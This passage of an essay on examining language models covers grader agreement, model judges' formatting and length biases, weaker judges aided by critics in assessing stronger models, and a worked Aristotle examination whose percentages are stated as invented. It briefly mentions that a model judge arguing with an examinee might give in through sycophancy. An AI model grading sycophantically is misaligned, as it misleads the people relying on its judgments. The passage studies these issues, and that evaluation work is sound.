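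Challen and Zilles also graded ten transcripts themselves, without seeing the models' grades. They agreed exactly on six and were two grades apart on one. Some of their disagreement disappeared once they combined the marks for different parts of the conversation in the same way. The rest came from how strictly each judged whether a student had produced an idea unprompted. Ten transcripts are too few to show which grader was right, but they suggest that graders need a rule for deciding when an idea counts as unprompted. Before giving any marks, a grader could note who first mentioned each important idea.

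An automated examiner can cause other problems for a grader. The one at New York University asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns in the first semester, according to *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*. Software that caught these turns and made the model try again reduced the figure to 11%. The examiner also tended to reword a question when students asked it to repeat one, which could change the question's meaning. A grader needs the exact wording of every question to judge the answer.

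### What model judges like

Many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It can grade thousands of transcripts, but it has biases of its own. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Soumik measured style bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

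When two people judged 30 of the pairs, they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, which might justify some preference for it, but the models seem to have graded the appearance of the work, as the mathematics teachers did in 1913.

The models differed more in how length affected their choices. When Soumik padded an answer to nearly three times its original length, Llama and both Gemini models tended to choose the padded version, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short one slightly more often, and GPT-4o chose each about equally often. When Soumik cut an answer off so that it was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. The bias toward whichever answer came first, which earlier researchers had also found, had almost disappeared.

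Soumik's most effective remedy was to have the judge reason step by step through a rubric, then repeat the comparison with the two answers in the opposite order. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, but no model agreed with people more than 71% of the time with any of the remedies. The judges are no longer the newest models, and newer ones may have different biases. Removing the formatting and limiting the length of answers before grading is easy enough.

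Using several models as judges can reveal differences in how generously they grade. The New York University system had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 score each transcript on five scales. In the first semester, all three gave the same initial score only 29% of the time, and Gemini's scores averaged more than three points out of 20 higher than Claude's. After each model read the others' reasons and revised its scores, all three agreed 74% of the time, but Gemini's scores were still about a point higher.

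*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* attributes the change in scores after discussion to reasoning, because the models cited evidence from the transcripts when they revised their scores. It also concedes that the models may have been drawn toward one another's scores. The scores from before the discussion are therefore the better measure of reliability. Likewise, a model judge should read a finished transcript rather than argue with the examinee, since sycophancy might lead it to give in.

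Even perfect agreement between graders wouldn't show that their marks measured understanding. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) compared marks with outside evidence. An AI system examined 247 computer science students about programs they had submitted, and the grader saw the transcript but not the program. The marks correlated at 0.42 with the students' grade averages and hardly at all with the quality of their code, which they could write with AI help. This is some evidence that the examination measured something about the students that their programs didn't show. But students with high averages may also write clearer answers, and the study did not compare the marks with those of human examiners.

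### Judging a stronger examinee

The examiner may also know less, or reason less well, than the model being examined. Such an examiner can sometimes still grade well, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and an examiner who has spent a week preparing a question about Epicurus may know that question better than a stronger model that has just seen it. But when the model says something unexpected, as McKeon did, the examiner may be unable to tell whether it is an insight or a mistake.

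In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge if a stronger model's answers to programming problems or logic puzzles are right. In one version, the judge saw only the stronger model's case for its answer. In the other, an independent critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. They used five pairs of models and scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers.

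The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, it mostly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. In one pair, Gemini 3 Flash judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Pro could solve 62.5%. A critic raised Flash's score as a judge by 14 points. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added almost no benefit.

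In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony to summarize. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't say for certain what makes a critic useful. They also used problems with answers that software could verify, and don't know whether the results carry over to subjects without such answers.

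In an examination on a philosophical text, the judge can at least check a critic's claims against the passage. Suppose a model says that Epicurus would have thought a painless murder harmless to everyone, and a critic objects that Epicurus denied only that being dead is bad for the person who is dead. A judge who might never have noticed the mistake can reread the argument and see that it does not rule out harm to the victim's family. If the critic had said only that the answer was superficial, the judge would have had nothing to check.

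## A seminar examination for a language model, worked through

An examiner can combine most of these precautions in a short examination on one passage. The answers and percentages in this example are invented. It uses the passage on happiness that Hutchins and Adler set in June 1932, but leaves out the six later thinkers their students had to discuss, because comparing Aristotle with Freud tests how many books a model knows as well as whether it can follow an argument.

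### The passage and the questions

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle sorts the things people choose by why they choose them. They choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things. They choose honor, pleasure, reason and virtue for their own sake, but also because they expect these to make them happy. Nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else. Aristotle calls something "final without qualification" if people always choose it for its own sake and never for anything else.

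The excerpt in the 1932 paper leaves out an earlier step. Aristotle says there that the chief good must be final and that, if several things are final, it is the most final of them. One of the questions depends on that step, so the examiner should give the model the whole passage. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The chief good is the most final thing there is.
2. Something that people always choose for itself, and never for anything else, is more final than anything they choose for the sake of something else.
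3. People always choose happiness for itself and never for anything else.
4. They choose everything else at least partly for the sake of something else.
5. So happiness is the chief good.

Premise 4 goes further than Aristotle, who names only a few of the things people choose, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The examiner asks the model to do six things:

1. Set out the argument as premises and a conclusion.
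2. Put it in plain words, without using "final", "end" or "good".
3. Give an example, not in the passage, of something people choose both for itself and for the sake of something else.
4. Say what would follow if people never chose honor for the sake of anything else, and everything else in the passage stayed the same.
5. Reply to two objections, each in its own copy of the conversation.
6. Do all of this again for an invented text.

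### Answers from understanding and from memory

Asked to state the argument, a model that understands the passage gives something like the five numbered lines. A model that remembers Aristotle only in outline might answer that everything has a function, that the human function is to reason, and that happiness is therefore rational activity in accordance with virtue. That is a fair summary of a different argument later in the same chapter.

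A model with a better memory will avoid this mistake because the question is standard. Haslanger's *Exercise #2*, for a philosophy course at MIT, asks students to summarize the same two paragraphs, and the University of Arkansas's *First Examination for Classical Ethical Theory* quotes some of the same sentences. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the argument.

If the examiner uses a logic solver to check the answer, a rule from Ryu and colleagues is useful. Whoever translates the answer into logic may not add, merge or reword any premise, so any gap in the model's answer stays visible. A model that lists only the goods Aristotle names would fail this check even though it had followed the text closely, so the examiner should ask what else the argument needs before marking the answer wrong.

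A model that understands the argument might restate it this way: "We want some things only for what they get us. We want others for themselves, but also because we think they'll make our lives go well. Nobody wants their life to go well in order to get something else, so that comes first." A model working from memory might write that happiness is the ultimate *telos*, complete and self-sufficient, toward which all human striving is directed. This answer avoids the forbidden words by using a Greek one, and it brings in self-sufficiency, which Aristotle treats as a separate reason for the same conclusion.

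**Giving an example.** A good example of something chosen both for itself and for the sake of something else would be a woman who sings in a choir because she loves singing and because she sees her sister there. Saying that people want money for what it buys would be a poor answer, because wealth is already in the passage and is something people choose only for the sake of something else. The examiner can follow up the good answer by asking how anyone could tell that the woman sings for its own sake. Aristotle's test for honor is whether people would still choose it if nothing came of it, so the model should say that she would keep singing if her sister left.

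**Changing a premise.** If people never chose honor for the sake of anything else, honor and happiness would both meet Aristotle's definition. His rule of picking the most final end would not decide between them, and the argument would no longer show that happiness is the chief good. A model working from memory might reply that happiness still comes first, because people seek honor in order to be happy. Aristotle held that view, but the examiner has asked the model to set it aside.

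Models do make this kind of mistake. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Among answers scoring below 60 out of 100, the share that departed from the premise ranged from 14.5% for GPT-5.5 to 38.8% for Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge was GPT-5.4, which may have favored its successor. The questions called for long, open-ended answers, so models would probably drift less on a five-line argument.

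The examiner can make the question harder by using an earlier passage, where Aristotle gives two reasons for denying that honor is the chief good. The first is that honor depends on the people who give it, whereas the chief good should be a person's own and hard to take away. The second is that people seek honor to assure themselves that they are good. The examiner asks which reason still works after the change. Only the first does, because the second depends on people choosing honor for the sake of something else. A model that repeated both reasons from a stored commentary would get this wrong.

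**Answering objections.** The examiner puts one of these to each copy of the conversation:

- "People would still want honor if it brought them nothing else. So honor is as final as happiness, and the passage hasn't shown that happiness is the chief good."
- "The passage compares happiness with only a few other things. So something else may be as final as happiness, and the passage hasn't shown that happiness is the chief good."

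The objection about honor is unsound. It shows that people choose honor for itself, which Aristotle accepts, but it ignores the other half of his definition. The objection about the short list is sound, because it attacks premise 4. A model that understands the argument will reject the unsound objection, accept the sound one, and say how to repair the argument, perhaps by claiming only that happiness is more final than the things Aristotle names. A model relying on memory might answer both objections by saying that honor depends on those who bestow it. That reply reaches the right verdict on the unsound objection without addressing the objection's mistake, and it is irrelevant to the sound one.

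The same person should write both objections. In the dataset of rated arguments, Cooper and colleagues found that the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak. They suspect that a model could score well on the dataset just by noticing the style.

### The invented text

The last part of the examination moves the argument to a port:

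"The chief officer of a port is the most independent one. An officer who always acts on his own judgment, and never on orders, is more independent than any officer who takes orders. The harbormaster always acts on his own judgment and never on orders. The pilot, the customs officer and the quartermaster use their own judgment too, but they also take orders from the harbormaster. So the harbormaster is the chief officer."

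The examiner then says that nobody gives the quartermaster orders. A model that follows the argument will answer that the port now has two equally independent officers, so the text no longer shows which of them is chief. No commentary on this text exists for a model to remember, but it could still rely on what it knows about ports and answer that the harbormaster is in charge because harbormasters run ports.

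The objections carry over easily. The unsound one is that the quartermaster was already using his own judgment, so he was as independent as the harbormaster. The sound one is that the port may have other officers whom the text doesn't mention.

Writing a text that differs from the original only in its subject is harder than it looks. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) pairs science problems that take the same steps but require different facts. In one pair, the solver finds the pressure of a gas in one problem and the acidity of a solution in the other, both times by recalling a formula, putting in the numbers and calculating. A model wrote the second problem of each pair. Three models then rated the pairs on whether the logic matched, the facts were independent, the difficulty was similar and each problem made sense on its own. Only 217 of the 429 candidates passed.

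The invented text about the port would probably match Aristotle's logic well but his difficulty less well, because one officer giving another orders is easier to picture than choosing one thing for the sake of another. A model that handled the port text but not Aristotle might therefore have found the ethics harder, even if its memory of Aristotle had not misled it. To check, the examiner could write another invented text about what people choose and why.

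### What the answers are worth

Suppose 95% of models that understand the passage can state the argument, and so can 70% of those that don't. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 70, or 1.36. On the question about honor, the figures are 85% and 20%, for a ratio of 4.25. If the two answers are independent, the combined ratio is 5.77. The table shows what an examiner should conclude after starting out 50% confident that the model understands the passage.

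| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model understands |
|---|---|---|
| States the argument correctly | 1.36 | 58% |
| Gets the changed premise right | 4.25 | 81% |
| Both right | 5.77 | 85% |
| States the argument, but gets the changed premise wrong | 0.25 | 20% |
| Both right, but the examiner asked a leading question about honor | 1.92 | 66% |

The last row assumes that the examiner asked, "Wouldn't honor then be as final as happiness?" instead of "What follows?", and that 60% of the models that don't understand would then get it right. The ratio for that question falls from 4.25 to 1.42. The careless wording removes more than half of what the two answers had added to the original 50%.

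The two answers may not be independent, so the examiner's estimate could be too high or too low. Among models that don't understand the passage, those that can state the argument may also be better at guessing. If 30% of them got the changed premise right instead of 20%, the examiner should be only 79% sure after two right answers. But these models may have recited the argument from a commentary, which would then mislead them about honor. If only 10% of them got the changed premise right, the examiner should be 92% sure.

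The 20% is probably too low for the best models of late 2026. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes two logic tasks that its creators worried would be too hard when they began work in late 2024. Those tasks are now the easiest in the benchmark, and elementary mistakes have become much rarer, though the best models still make some. A leading model would probably pass every question about the port. To learn much about such a model, an examiner would need an argument with more steps, such as Aristotle's argument about the human function.

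### An experiment to compare the methods

Invented percentages can't settle whether a conversation is a better test than a list of fixed questions. To find out, researchers could give both examinations to the same models on the same texts. The same people would mark all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Later, the researchers would test every model on arguments that neither examination had used. The better examination would be the one whose marks more accurately predicted the results of that later test.

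Researchers have already judged benchmarks by how well a model's results on one predict its rank on another that measures the same ability (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025). Their method chooses each question from a fixed pool based on how well the model has done so far, so stronger models get harder questions. With ten questions per benchmark, its predicted ranks were about half as far off as those from an earlier method of choosing a small set of questions.

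The experiment should include this method as a third examination. A human examiner adjusts the difficulty of the questions and also responds to what the model has said, while Hofmann and colleagues' software only adjusts the difficulty. If the conversation predicted no better than the software, there would be little point in paying an examiner to read each answer before asking the next question. However, someone would first have to measure how difficult each question is. Hofmann and colleagues did this using existing results from 102 models, but nobody has comparable results for questions about Aristotle.

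A fair comparison would spend the same amount on both examinations. A conversation costs more than a single question, so the fixed examination should get more questions. Kim and colleagues estimated that a round of evaluation cost about 7 cents with their interviewer and 1 cent when a model judge marked a single answer. At those prices, each interview should be compared with about seven fixed questions. Human graders would cost far more than either, so the experimenters should include the graders' time in the cost.

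*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing models on 52 hard mathematics problems. In one, a model could ask a judge whether its intermediate steps were right. In the other, it made several separate attempts, using about as many tokens in total. Models scored considerably higher when they could ask. But the judge had the solution, and although it could answer questions about steps only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant", its answers gave the models information they lacked in the other condition. The higher scores therefore don't show that the conversation is a better measure of what a model understands. The token count also left out the tokens the judge used.

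A poor examiner could make conversation look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues found fault with about 6% of GPT-4o's follow-up questions and 14% of its feedback when it acted as an interviewer. It sometimes criticized points that the model it was interviewing had got right, or treated the reference solution as the only correct one. Someone should therefore review a sample of the conversations before anyone sees the results.

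The choice of grader also affects scores. In another of Yue and colleagues' tests, models built web pages from a vague description and answers to yes-or-no questions. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 57 with one judge and 31 with another, but the ranking of the models changed much less.

**The unseen arguments.** Half of the final test should be in writing and half in conversation, with separate results for each. If it were all in conversation, the conversational examination would have an unfair advantage, since both would partly measure skill at conversation. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), for instance, two DeepSeek models each diagnosed about 64% of cases correctly from a complete summary, but only 29.4% and 18.0% when they had to gather the information in conversation. GPT-5.4, however, did better in conversation.

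Two teams should also each write a set of unseen arguments without consulting each other. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes from psychology the principle that two independent tests of one ability should correlate strongly. If models that did well on one team's arguments did badly on the other's, a general ability to follow arguments might not exist, so neither examination could be relied on to predict it.

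Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the scores of 96 versions and settings of leading models on 12 benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation. An examination on Aristotle could therefore predict how well models handle other arguments just by identifying the generally stronger models. To be worth giving, it has to predict this better than a model's average score on ordinary benchmarks does.

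The closest existing experiment shows why the examination needs a baseline. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 people, who then said what they would do in 25 moral dilemmas. Another model read the interviews and predicted their answers. For the 26 people who had answered both tailored follow-up questions and four fixed ones, the predictions were right 40.2% of the time with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing the most common answer did about as well as either.

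This result is a reason not to assume that tailored questions reveal more, but it isn't strong evidence about examinations. The interviewer asked about people's lives and characters, not the dilemmas, and Su and colleagues found that most wrong predictions concerned choices on which the interview had no useful evidence. The same interviews did help the model guess people's personality types. An examiner who asks about one argument to predict how a model handles others takes a similar but smaller risk, since the questions and the final test at least call for the same kind of reasoning.

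The hardest limit to overcome is the number of models. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.7 between the examination and the final test would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.85, so wide that we could not detect a small advantage for either method. Adding several versions of the same model would help less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What each result would mean

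If the conversation predicted best, Adler's preference for oral examinations would be right for language models too, and developers would have a reason to pay for examiners. The experimenters should then check whether the advantage was larger on famous texts than on invented ones. An advantage only on famous texts would suggest that follow-up questions help mainly by getting past memorized answers. In that case, changing a premise in a written question might do the same for less money.

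If the fixed questions did better, it would mean that asking about more points is more useful than pursuing a few of them. Examiners could still use conversations to discover mistakes nobody had thought of, then write fixed questions to test for them in other models.

A tie would also favor the fixed questions in practice, since anyone can repeat them exactly. But before calling the result a tie, the experimenters would have to say how large a difference they could have missed with so few models.

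Both examinations might also predict no better than the benchmark average does. The models might still have understood Aristotle, because a model, like a student, may understand one argument well and the next one badly. In that case, an examiner could learn little from one passage about how well the model understood others, and would have to ask it about Locke to find out whether it understood Locke.
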